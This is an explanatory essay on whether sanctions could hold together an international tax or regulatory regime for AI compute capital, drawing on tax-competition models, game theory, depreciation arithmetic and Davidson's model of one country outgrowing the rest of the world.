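# Why sanctions may fail to hold together an international tax or regulatory regime for AI capital

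## The competition for AI capital and the argument about sanctions

Tax competition occurs when governments set taxes to attract capital from one another. It has shaped corporate taxes for decades and now affects artificial intelligence (AI) too, because the machines that run AI are expensive and can be located in any country with enough electricity. If ten states agree to tax data centres at a common rate and an eleventh offers a rate of zero, a company planning its next data centre will at least consider the eleventh.

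Whether it goes there depends on the size of the tax. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the United States is worth roughly $10 billion over its lifetime. In their model, opening a year late reduces that value by about $543 million, and losing typical American state tax breaks reduces it by $338 million. So if the common tax took 3 percent of lifetime value, or $300 million, the company would pay it rather than wait an extra year for a site in the zero-tax state. If the tax took 10 percent, or $1 billion, the company would do better in the zero-tax state even with the delay.

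The agreement among the ten states is a regime, and the eleventh state is a defector, whether it left the regime or never joined. They compete for compute capital, meaning the chips, data centres and power supply that run AI and, later, the robots and factories that AI operates. A regime can also consist of common rules, such as mandatory safety tests, which cost operators money much as a tax does, and a defector can offer looser ones. The usual remedy is exclusion. The states in the regime, called the excluders, cut the defector off from trade, finance, technology or their markets. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that exclusion could fail in a highly automated economy because the defector might outgrow the excluders.

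### Taxing the machines and taxing their use

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of "compute tax". A tax on the stock charges the owner for holding chips and data centres, while a tax on use charges for what the machines produce, for instance by the token, the unit of text that a language model reads or writes. A 4 percent annual tax on $5 billion of machines raises $200 million a year whether the chips run or sit idle. The model data centre of Phillips-Robins and colleagues earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a tax of a little over 8 percent on its sales would raise about the same amount if every customer paid it.

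Korinek and Lockwood argue that not every customer should pay the tax. They rely on a classic result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that a government that needs revenue does less damage by taxing final consumption than by taxing the inputs firms use in production. A household would therefore pay tax on its chatbot subscription, but a drug company would pay none on the computing it buys for research. The economist Brian Albrecht is harsher about all of these proposals. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), he points out that a tax on use with an exemption for businesses is just an ordinary sales tax on AI services, and he objects to calling it a compute tax.

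Korinek and Lockwood think the stock tax becomes important only at a later stage, when AI systems hold most capital and spend much of what it produces on their own purposes. A consumption tax does not reach that spending. In their simplest model, the best tax rate on the AI's capital is then 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's welfare relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent.

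In a regime among states, where a tax falls due determines whether owners can escape it by moving their machines. An owner can escape a stock tax by building in another country, but not a tax on final use, which falls due where the customer lives. A token tax that the producer pays at the site of the machines is as easy to escape as a stock tax. The argument about sanctions therefore applies to stock taxes and to rules that bind the operator of the machines.

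### Where compute capital stands today

Most AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and production data to estimate in October 2026 that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up there and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI count found that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the European Union has less than 5 percent.

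Chinese officials and scientists sometimes give a more even split. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reported the engineer Wu Hequan's figures of 46 percent for the United States and 21 percent for China. Wu was describing computing capacity in general, which presumably includes ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so the two sets of figures may not conflict.

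These shares could change quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. At that pace, capacity that existed a year ago makes up only about 30 percent of today's total. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a defector would have to persuade only a handful of boards.

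The most important potential defector is the United States, the world's largest economy, rather than a small island with a low tax rate. A regime without the United States would cover little more than a quarter of the world's AI compute.

### Whether a common tax is desirable

Economists disagree about whether states should want such a regime. Trammell and Patel want one because of inequality. Capital has historically earned between 20 and 40 percent of income in rich countries, and its owners could not raise that share indefinitely by adding machines, because machines lose value when there are too few workers to run them. Once machines need no workers, that limit disappears, and people's incomes depend on how much wealth they own. Wealth is distributed far more unequally than income. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), the United States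 scores 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. Supporters can also cite lost revenue, since Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of output, falls towards zero as capital's share of income rises towards one.

Opponents answer that tax competition has done more good than harm. *The Tax Cartel*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that average corporate tax rates in OECD countries fell from about 47 percent in 1980 to about 23 percent in 2023, while revenue from those taxes held steady or rose. It argues that competition gives governments a reason to offer better taxes and services, and that high corporate taxes slow growth and lower wages. It cites a study of nine European countries in which an extra dollar of corporate tax cut the wage bill by about 75 cents. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*,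 makes the same point about wages in reply to Trammell and Patel. Albrecht argues that investors who can move their money anywhere require the same return after tax, so a tax on capital raises the return they need before tax and lowers wages. A worldwide tax would stop them from escaping it abroad, but people could still spend their money instead of investing it, and some machines would never be built.

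The OECD record comes from economies in which people do most of the work, so it is weak evidence about largely automated ones. Albrecht's point about wages also weakens as wages shrink, though he expects a long transition and is mainly concerned with that period. His point about saving still applies, and Trammell and Patel concede it. They expect a capital tax to reduce growth more in an automated economy than it does now, but would accept the slower growth to limit inequality. Whether a regime could hold is a separate question, because the merits of a tax do not determine whether states can enforce it.

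### Trammell and Patel's argument

Trammell and Patel make their case against sanctions in only a few paragraphs near the end of their essay. The argument can be laid out as the following premises.

1. Capital is more mobile than labour. People care a great deal about where they live and much less about where their machines are. Nobody ships a finished factory abroad, but its owner can build the next one there.
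2. Automation makes capital more mobile still. Equipment wears out or goes out of date sooner, so new investment soon outweighs old. Robot factories need no skilled local workforce. Some capital may even operate in international waters or in space, outside every state's jurisdiction.
3. Today's tax havens are small, and punishing them is cheap. The size of a country's economy depends mainly on its population and its technology, so a low tax rate does not make a haven large. Other states can hurt it badly at little cost to themselves, as the United States did when it made Switzerland give up bank secrecy.
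4. Capital that multiplies itself need not stay small. Under capital-driven growth, which needs no additional human labour because machines can produce more machines, the country that attracts the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined.
5. A country of that size could threaten, economically or militarily, any state that tried to sanction it.

If all five hold, the excluders become the weaker side, and the regime loses its means of enforcement.

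The authors say only that this "might" be true, and they make no claim about when full automation will arrive. They also say AI could strengthen sanctions if it becomes very good at monitoring agreements, so that punishment comes sooner, and at making binding commitments, so that states believe the threat. They call that hope tenuous but conclude that a global capital tax is "perhaps not entirely hopeless".

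The first two premises are the least controversial. Even Albrecht, who rejects the tax, accepts that AI capital will be mobile and bases his own case on it. The argument depends most on premise 4, which combines several claims. One state has to win most of the new capital, its machines have to multiply without much help from abroad, and both have to happen before the other states act. Hosting capital is also different from owning it. A state with a zero rate collects no tax from the foreign-owned factories within its borders, so they strengthen its government only to the extent that it can command them.

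### Two games that both pass for coordination failure

The term "coordination failure", which people often use for the collapse of such a regime, covers two situations that need different remedies. A small game-theory table can distinguish them. States A and B each choose between keeping the common tax and offering a zero rate. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and *t* is what a state gets by undercutting a partner that keeps the tax.

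| | B keeps the tax | B offers zero |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the tax** | 3, 3 | 0, *t* |
| **A offers zero** | *t*, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The value of *t* determines which cells are Nash equilibria.

Suppose *t* is 5 because the undercutter attracts much of its partner's capital. If B keeps the tax, A gets 5 by offering zero and 3 by keeping it. If B offers zero, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by keeping the tax. A therefore does better by offering zero whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, although each would get 3 if both kept the tax. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is the bottom right cell.

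Now let *t* be 2, either because little capital moves or because the undercutter also loses something it values. A state then does best to keep the tax if its partner keeps it, since 3 is more than 2, but still does best to offer zero if its partner does. This is an assurance game with two equilibria, and mistrust alone can keep the states in the worse one, where both offer zero. If A thinks B will keep the tax with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* from keeping it and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from offering zero, so A keeps the tax whenever *p* is above one half.

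States can overcome mistrust by reassuring each other. They can publish registers of their data centres, let inspectors in, or agree that the tax starts only once enough of them have ratified it. Any measure that raises *p* above one half is enough, without penalties. Reassurance does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is certain its partner will cooperate gains even more by undercutting it. Cooperation there requires a penalty large enough to reduce the payoff from undercutting, which is 5, to below 3.

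A penalty of 3 lowers it to 2, which produces the assurance game. So the states still need some reassurance even when enforcement succeeds, because if both offer zero, neither is left to punish the other.

Trammell and Patel write that all countries will have a strong interest in solving the coordination problem. That is true in both games, since both states prefer 3 to 1, so it does not show which game they are in. But the worry about sanctions applies to the prisoner's dilemma. In the table's terms, automation raises *t* because more capital moves and it keeps multiplying after it moves. The defector's growth also shrinks the penalty that the others can impose.

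When there is no outside enforcer, the standard way to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is to repeat the game. A state that undercuts gets 5 once and then 1 in every later year, because its partner responds with a zero rate of its own. A state that keeps the tax gets 3 every year. A state does better by keeping the tax if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. This calculation assumes that the payoff table is the same every year. If the capital that moves in the first year builds more capital in the second, the undercutting state becomes larger, and its partner's zero rate may no longer reduce its payoff to 1.

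## How a lower tax moves compute capital to one jurisdiction

The payoff table is based on the assumption that a state with a lower tax draws capital away from its partner. The amount of capital that moves depends mainly on how steeply machines lose value as more of them are put in the same place. The speed depends on how soon investors have new machines to place.

### The standard model of tax competition

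George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski published the usual model of tax competition in 1986, and John Wilson published a closely related one the same year. Keen and Konrad build their survey, *The theory of international tax competition and coordination*, around this model and one other.

The model has *n* identical states, each with a fixed number of workers, and a fixed world stock of capital. A state with *k* units of capital produces *f*(*k*). The last unit earns *f*′(*k*) before tax, and this return falls as capital arrives because the same workers have to run more machines. *f*″(*k*), which is negative, measures how steeply it falls. Investors care only about the return after tax, so they move capital until *f*′(*k*) − τ, where τ is the state's tax per unit of capital, is the same everywhere.

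In the original papers governments look after their residents' welfare. It is simpler to suppose that each government wants as much revenue as possible and takes the other states' rates as given. Say one state raises its tax slightly. Some capital leaves and spreads evenly over the other *n* − 1 states. Its departure raises the return at home and lowers the return elsewhere, and the outflow stops once these two changes together make up for the extra tax. For each unit of extra tax, (*n* − 1)/(*n*|*f*″|) units of capital leave. The state gains *k* in revenue from the higher rate and loses τ on every unit that goes. Gain and loss balance at

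τ = *k*|*f*″(*k*)| × *n*/(*n* − 1)

Suppose two states have $100 billion of machines each. The last machine earns 20 percent a year before tax, and that return falls by 0.05 percentage points with every extra $1 billion. The formula gives a tax of 100 × 0.05 × 2 = 10 percent, so each state collects $10 billion. If one state cuts its rate to 9 percent, $10 billion of machines move in and it collects 9 percent of $110 billion, or $9.9 billion. If it raises its rate to 11 percent, $10 billion of machines leave and it collects 11 percent of $90 billion, also $9.9 billion, so neither change raises its revenue. With ten such states the equilibrium tax is 5.6 percent, and it approaches 5 percent as the number of states grows.

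The two states could do better together. At a common rate of 15 percent no capital would have any reason to move, and each would collect $15 billion. (The model has no saving in it, so it leaves out the machines that a higher tax would stop people from building.)

### What the first defector gains, and for how long

If one of the two jurisdictions breaks the agreement to tax at 15 percent, it raises the most revenue by charging 12.5 percent. That rate attracts $25 billion of machines and brings in $15.6 billion a year, $0.6 billion more than under the agreement, until its partner responds. Meanwhile, the partner's revenue falls to $11.25 billion. The partner's best reply is 11.25 percent, the defector's best reply to that is about 10.6 percent, and both rates keep falling towards 10 percent. By then the defector collects $10 billion a year, a third less than under the agreement.

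A patient state would turn down such a poor bargain. But the gain from undercutting a partner depends on how steeply returns fall as capital arrives. If they fall by only 0.01 percentage points with each extra $1 billion of capital, a state that taxes at 13 percent while its partner taxes at 15 attracts every machine in both states, and its revenue rises from $15 billion to $26 billion.

Governments match each other's tax cuts, at least in part. *Global Taxation and National Welfare States* (Jha and Mukherjee, 2023) surveys the evidence. It cites a study by Michael Devereux and colleagues, which found that a country lowered its headline corporate tax rate by 0.7 percentage points when the average rate elsewhere fell by one point. Another, by Duane Swank, found that other rich democracies cut their rates by 1.1 points for every point the United States cut.

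A first defector's advantage is temporary unless something holds the capital in place after the others have matched the offer. Agglomeration rent, the extra return that capital earns from being near related capital, may do this. A contract can also do it, though more crudely. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Ohio's utilities regulator makes large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The regulator wanted to protect other customers from the cost of unused power lines, but the rule presumably also makes an operator who has signed such a contract more reluctant to leave the building empty and put the next generation of chips abroad.

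### What full automation does to the equilibrium tax

The equilibrium tax in the formula depends on *f*″, which measures how quickly the return on extra capital falls. Once machines need no workers, a second robot factory is about as useful as the first, so *f*″ and the equilibrium tax both go to zero.

*Does Tax Competition Really Promote Growth?*, by Koethenbuerger and Lockwood, starts from the extreme case in which any state that sets its tax slightly below the rest captures all the capital in the economy. It uses an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital. The only equilibrium tax in this case is zero. Growth in the model is then as fast as it can be, which opponents of capital taxes would count in favour of the outcome.

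A real automated economy would not quite match this case, because it would still need land, minerals and energy. In a common textbook version of *f*, where capital earns a fixed share α of income, the equilibrium tax is (1 − α) × *n*/(*n* − 1) of the return before tax. With ten states and α at 30 percent, that is 78 percent of the return. No government taxes capital so heavily, and the model's tax levels are unreliable because it assumes that governments care only about revenue and that capital cannot shrink. Its prediction that the tax falls as capital's share of income rises is more reliable. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5 percent. If these were the only scarce input left, α would be 95 percent and the tax would be 5.6 percent of the return. For machines that earn 20 percent a year, that is about 1.1 percent of their value each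 year, and the state would in effect be charging for its land and energy.

Risk could keep the tax higher. Koethenbuerger and Lockwood give each state its own random good and bad years, so that investors want some capital in each. With two states and equal taxes, they split their money evenly. If one state has the lower tax, the share that goes there is

½ + (tax gap)/(2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly return. At σ = 20 percent, a gap of one point raises the low-tax state's share from 50 to 62.5 percent, and it takes a gap of four points to move everything. When states are few and risk is high, their taxes can even end up above what a single world government would choose, because each state ignores the harm its tax does to foreign savers.

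It is unclear how much this result protects a regime, because it assumes that returns in the two states are uncorrelated. Data centres in different countries run the same chips and sell into the same market, so a fall in the price of AI services would hit all of them at once. If returns in the two states have a correlation of 0.9, σ² in the formula shrinks to a tenth of its value, and a gap of 0.4 points is enough to move all the capital. The remaining risks are specific to a place, such as war, blackouts or confiscation. A state with a reputation for confiscation would struggle to attract data centres even if it charged no tax.

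### Why small states undercut

The states so far have been identical. The second model in Keen and Konrad's survey, from Kanbur and Keen's *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (1993), covers states that differ in size. In this model, moving capital has a cost that rises with the amount moved. Agrawal's *Limits to Competition* (2024) extends the model to three states and solves for the tax rates.

Suppose the world has $300 billion of machines, with $140 billion in each of two large states and $20 billion in a small one. Between any two states, each percentage point of difference in tax moves $5 billion of machines to the state with the lower rate. In Agrawal's solution, the large states then charge 11.6 percent and the small one charges 6.8 percent. The small state attracts $24 billion of machines from each large state, which brings its total to $68 billion, and collects $4.6 billion in tax. It would have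 collected $2.3 billion if it had matched the large states' rate.

When the small state lowers its tax rate by one point, it loses $0.2 billion in revenue on the machines it already had, and $10 billion worth of machines move in from elsewhere. A large state making the same cut loses $1.4 billion for the same inflow.

This gives small states a reason to resist joining a regime. Kanbur and Keen found that the smaller of two countries loses if both adopt any common rate between the ones they chose separately. In a paper on partial tax coordination, Sugahara traces the same objection to 1991 work by Sam Bucovetsky and John Wilson. In the example above, a common rate would have to exceed 23 percent for the small state to earn as much as it does by undercutting.

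The small state is more likely to accept a minimum tax, because it can still charge less than its neighbours. If all three states agree on a floor of 9 percent, the large states raise their rates to 12.3 percent and every state collects more than before, including the small state, which gets $4.8 billion. If the floor is 11.6 percent, the small state's revenue drops to $4.2 billion. Agrawal similarly finds that, in general, where most states are large, a minimum tax helps every state only if they do not differ too much in size.

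The United States has less reason than any other state to undercut a regime for revenue, because it already hosts nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute. It would give up tax on that compute to attract some of the remaining quarter. It might still stay outside the regime for other reasons, such as keeping its lead or sparing its companies the tax. And a state of any size can avoid most of the lost revenue by cutting the tax only on machines not yet built.

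### Each closed haven makes the next one more profitable

If small states are the likely defectors, a regime will probably face several, and it may try to deal with them one by one. Elsayyad and Konrad (2010) argue in *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* that this costs more than dealing with them all at once. They model a high-tax country and two tax havens that hide savers' money for a fee. Some savers never send their money abroad. Some would use only one particular haven, because of its language or legal system. The rest use whichever haven charges less.

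Suppose a country has $1,000 billion of savings and its tax takes 10 percent of it. Of that, $500 billion never leaves, $100 billion belongs to loyal clients of each of two havens, and $300 billion belongs to clients who shop around. Either haven could ignore the shoppers, charge its loyal clients the full 10 percent, and earn $10 billion. Competition for the shoppers keeps each haven's average income at that level. If one haven closes, its loyal clients bring their money home, and the other haven can charge the full 10 percent to its own clients and all the shoppers. Its income rises from $10 billion to $40 billion.

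In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, a high-tax country can pay two tax havens to close. If it makes a joint offer that holds only when both accept, it can pay $10 billion to each. If it negotiates with one at a time, the first settles for $10 billion but the second demands $40 billion. They prove that buying out the havens one at a time is never worth the money in their model. Closing only one is worse than doing nothing, because the country's savers then pay higher fees to the remaining haven. A government that has to buy them out one at a time pays less in total if it starts with the larger haven.

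The model uses payments rather than punishments mainly to keep the algebra simple, and an important part of its result also applies to exclusion. To make the last haven stop being a haven, the countries excluding it would have to threaten it with a loss of more than $40 billion, when a quarter of that would have been enough while it still had a rival.

Closing one haven benefits the other less when clients are loyal to a particular haven. Without loyal clients, two havens compete until their fees fall to zero, and closing one gives the other the entire market. Fully automated capital would be closer to that case because it needs no particular workforce. But a bank can accept hidden deposits almost without limit, whereas a haven for data centres has to find power for each one. For some years, the capacity of its electricity grid might limit how much the remaining haven gains.

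### The arithmetic of new investment

The models above let capital move at once. In practice it moves as owners build new machines in one place and let old ones wear out in another, and this can be put in a formula. Let the world's capital grow at a rate *g* and let machines depreciate at a rate *d*. Suppose that from some date all new investment, including the replacement of worn-out machines, goes to the defector. The regime's own stock then shrinks at the rate *d* while the world total grows at the rate *g*, so after *t* years the regime's share of world capital is its initial share multiplied by

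exp(−(*g* + *d*)*t*)

Growth and depreciation count equally. The table shows the fraction of its initial share that the regime still has. The rates compound continuously, so at 100 percent growth the stock grows to 2.7 times its size in a year.

| Growth | Depreciation | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 95% | 78% | 13.9 years |
| 5% | 30% | 70% | 17% | 2 years |
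| 100% | 0 | 37% | 0.7% | 8 months |
| 100% | 30% | 27% | 0.2% | 6 months |

In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor then reinvests all earnings in the other. They say the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at an interest rate of 5 percent, or after one year at 100 percent. The formula gives about eight years at 5 percent and about five months at 100 percent, so their estimates are, if anything, a little cautious.

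Their example leaves out depreciation, which matters a lot for AI chips. They cite a 2020 estimate that graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, lose 30 percent of their value a year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent for capital in general. With 30 percent depreciation, the formula gives 14 months instead of eight years, even with the economy still growing at an ordinary 5 percent. A regime could therefore lose its chips this way long before self-replicating robot factories exist.

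Buildings and power lines last longer than chips. If chips make up half of a site's value and lose 30 percent in the first year, while the other half loses 5 percent, the site loses 17.5 percent that year. At 5 percent growth, the regime's share then halves in about three years. An owner with a good building and a working grid connection may also prefer to install replacement chips there.

That last possibility contradicts the assumption that all new investment leaves. If only a fraction φ of it goes to the defector, the regime's share approaches 1 − φ instead of zero, at the same speed *g* + *d*. For example, suppose a regime starts with 90 percent of world capital and loses 60 percent of new investment. With 5 percent growth and 30 percent depreciation, its share falls to 49 percent after five years and approaches 40 percent in the long run.

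So growth and depreciation determine how fast capital moves, and φ determines how much of it eventually moves. Trammell and Patel give three reasons to expect automation to make capital more mobile. The faster turnover of equipment affects speed, while the freedom from local workforces and from national territory affects φ. With faster growth alone, a regime's share of capital would still end up equal to the share of new investment it can attract, but it would reach that level sooner.

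### How mobile capital has been so far

The historical evidence for a race to the bottom in capital taxes is weaker than is often claimed. Jha and Mukherjee report that, across 155 countries between 1975 and 2015, those with fewer restrictions on capital flows tended to tax capital less. Countries with larger markets set higher corporate taxes, much as Kanbur and Keen's model predicts. But a study of 15 European Union countries found no significant effect of globalisation on capital taxes. Between 1960 and 2010, the average tax rate on capital fell from about 40 to 25 percent in the United States, while in the other rich countries of the sample it rose to roughly the American level.

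Devereux and colleagues found that countries compete over headline tax rates, which determine where a multinational wants to report its profits. They found much less competition over the effective marginal rate. This is the tax on one more unit of actual investment after allowances, and it is the rate that should matter for where a company builds.

Cui (2023), in *The Mirage of Mobile Capital*, goes further and doubts that mobile capital explains much in international taxation. Patents, software and brands make up a growing part of what large companies own, and a company can use them in every country at once. Cui argues that it makes little sense to say that such assets move between countries, or that countries compete for them. Cui also thinks there is almost no evidence that countries compete for productive capital, and points out that governments may copy each other's headline rates simply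 because they learn from each other.

This is a serious objection to the usual account of corporate tax, but it is weaker for compute capital. Cui accepts that countries have to compete for physical equipment, because it can be used in only one place at a time and manufacturers can sell new equipment almost anywhere. AI chips fit that description about as well as any capital has. A trained model is closer to Cui's patents, since copies can run in many countries at once, though each copy needs chips somewhere. The past record may therefore be a poor guide to how compute capital will respond to tax. Still, anyone who expects physical capital to move to low-tax countries has the burden of proof, because on the whole it has not done so yet.

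### Tax, power and speed in the location of data centres

American states have exempted data centres from sales tax for years, which offers a more direct test. The audit commission of Virginia's legislature estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by data centres that used the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. That is far higher than usual for business incentives. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed research on American incentives in 2018 and concluded that they tip somewhere between 2 and 25 percent of the decisions of the firms that receive them. Data centres may be different because equipment makes up so much of their cost, owners replace it every few years, and competing states offer the same exemption. Still, the 90 percent figure is an estimate of what companies would have done without the exemption, which could not be observed.

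It also describes a choice among places with the same currency, the same federal law and, at the time, enough electricity. When electricity is scarce, how soon a site can connect to the grid matters more. In the data-centre model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, typical state tax breaks are worth about as much as avoiding seven and a half months of delay, if the cost of delay builds up evenly over the year, so a site that can connect eight months sooner is worth more than one that offers all of those tax breaks. Trammell and Patel likewise attribute American data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states to the region's oil.

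Some American states where companies want to build data centres have begun to offer them less favourable terms. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax directly on data centres' electricity use, and that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their data-centre incentives or attach conditions to them. They warn that taxes on electricity or water could lead companies to look for the cheapest jurisdiction, including abroad, but they do not measure how many would.

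Other governments are moving in the opposite direction. India's budget of February 2026 offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services sold to customers worldwide from data centres in India. Sales to customers in India have to go through an Indian reseller. This is close to the best policy in the model for a state with few such machines of its own, which is to exempt business that could go elsewhere and keep the power to tax business that serves the local market. A destination-based tax, levied where customers use a service, relies on the same power. It is hard to say how much investment the holiday will add, because Google and Microsoft had both announced Indian data-centre projects worth more than $10 billion in late 2025, before the offer.

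Because delay is costly, data centre owners have a reason to stay in a regime whose members can supply power quickly, but the regime's own rules can also cause delay. Based on figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a safety test or permit that delayed the opening of a $10 billion data centre by six months would cost its owner around $270 million, about as much as a tax of 2.7 percent of the site's lifetime value. A defector with no such rule could attract that owner without lowering any tax.

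## How the country that attracts the capital could outgrow the rest

A country can host most of the world's compute capital and still have a modest economy, because today's machines can't produce much without people. The size of its economy depends on how much they can produce on their own.

Trammell and Patel illustrate the limit with an extreme case, in a footnote about post-war Britain and France. In this case, each worker can use only a certain amount of equipment at once, and any more is worthless. A haven with 500,000 workers who can each run $400,000 of machines would have a use for $200 billion of machines, and even a tax rate of zero would not make more machines useful.

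If capital earns a third of income, as it roughly does now, a textbook economy that gets ten times as many machines produces 2.15 times as much. At the 95 percent share that Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, expect after full automation, it would produce 8.9 times as much. A country that attracts capital with a low tax rate could therefore become a large economy.

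Their simplest model of an automated economy is

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *B* is what a worker produces. *A* is what a machine produces in a year, measured in machines. If *A* is 0.4 and owners reinvest half of the output, the stock of machines grows by 20 percent a year before wear and tear, without a single extra worker.

Estimates of how fast machines could multiply are much higher than that. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate that the country's physical capital could double about once a year if labour were free. A later instalment, *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, shortens the doubling time to four to eight months. These are maximum rates for an economy that concentrates on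 making machines, and a real economy would first have to expand its metal and machinery industries. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, according to *The industrial explosion*.

To pull ahead of the others, a country has to grow faster than they do or draw machines away from them. Fast growth alone is not enough, because if the number of machines doubles every year in every country, a country with a tenth of them keeps a tenth.

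### Davidson's model

Trammell and Patel cite Tom Davidson for the claim that one country might outgrow the rest of the world combined. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which sets out his argument, assumes that a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. An economy twice as large then grows twice as fast. If *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant, output after *t* years is

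*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Suppose two blocs start at 60 and 40 and do not trade with each other. If *k* is 0.0005, the first initially grows at 3 percent a year and the second at 2 percent.

| Year | First bloc | Second bloc | First bloc's share | First bloc's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% |
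| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% |

The second bloc reaches any given size about 17 years after the first. That delay matters little when growth is 3 percent, but it leaves an enormous gap in output when growth is 300 percent. Four months into the thirty-fourth year, the formula gives the first bloc infinite output and the second an output of only 120.

Davidson's argument holds even though no real economy becomes infinite. In his example, a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger is 14 years ahead at today's growth rates. If it stays 14 years ahead and output eventually doubles every two years, that lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy will be 128 times as large as the other country's.

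The curve has a mixed record. Open Philanthropy found that over the long run of human history, the world economy has on average doubled faster as it grew. But *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same curve to two thousand years of world population data. Their fit predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

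Davidson relies more on a mechanism than on the historical fit. Once machines can do all the work, output can be reinvested in labour as well as equipment, and the extra labour produces more output. In Trammell and Korinek's equation, growth is exponential at a steady rate if the level of technology, *A*, is fixed. Growth speeds up only if *A* rises, in which case the number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next. Scarce land weakens this effect. With a land share of 5 percent, their formula turns technological progress of 1 percent a year into steady growth of 20 percent a year. This is very fast, but an economy's size no longer makes it grow faster.

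### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

The bloc of 60 might be four countries of 15 each, and the outcome then depends on whether they trade freely with one another. If they do, they grow like a single economy of 60 and outgrow the economy of 40, as in the table. If they don't trade with one another, each starts with growth of only 0.75 percent a year, and after 45 years the economy of 40 reaches 400 while the four together produce 91.

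Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter. He thinks AI could take it past half, and points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. A similar rise would take the American share to about 72 percent. The precedent is loose, because Britain's share rose from only 1 percent to 8 percent, and over four centuries. It is easier to imagine a bloc outgrowing the rest, because by his figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce just over half of world output.

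This threshold matters for sanctions because exclusion creates exactly the situation in the model, with the excluders trading among themselves and the defector on its own. A defector with less than half of world output falls further behind the longer the exclusion lasts. Above half, the excluders fall behind. (This leaves out what either side loses when it can no longer buy essential parts from the other.)

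### Whether technology stays in the leading country

Davidson's equation also assumes that one country's technological advances don't spread to others. If both blocs used the same technology as soon as either invented it, they would have the same *A* and grow at the same rate. The split would stay at 60 to 40 however fast they grew.

Davidson considers the most serious objection to his argument to be that countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with more computation per answer, made similar models much easier to build. Customers can train their own models on the output of an AI they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

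The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. If American firms had the best AI, most of the factories, workers and raw materials it could make more productive would still be abroad. Davidson expects those firms to compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, who would use them to build robots in Germany. Those robots would then build the next generation there. Each sale would make both parties richer but reduce America's future share of world output. To prevent that, the government would have to forbid sales that its companies wanted to make.

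He therefore concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is that a group of democracies extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI to run the economy.

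How much copying helps depends on the delay and on how fast output grows. Suppose a follower can copy everything six months late. If output doubles every year, the follower is about 71 percent as large as it would be with no delay, but if output doubles every month, it is one sixty-fourth as large. Copying might also speed up, since followers could use capable AI to do it. In a 2026 conversation with Patel and Trammell, the economist Alex Imas said that if open models, which anyone can download and run, stay six to nine months behind the best ones, everybody will soon have AI that can do all human work. That delay would be short enough to keep followers competitive if output doubles every year or two, but probably not if it doubles every month.

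### The dispute over explosive growth

Many economists doubt that growth will accelerate much. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the slowest tasks, or "weak links", hold back the rest. In one calculation, AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of the economy. Total output rises by only about 18 percent, because people still have to do the other half.

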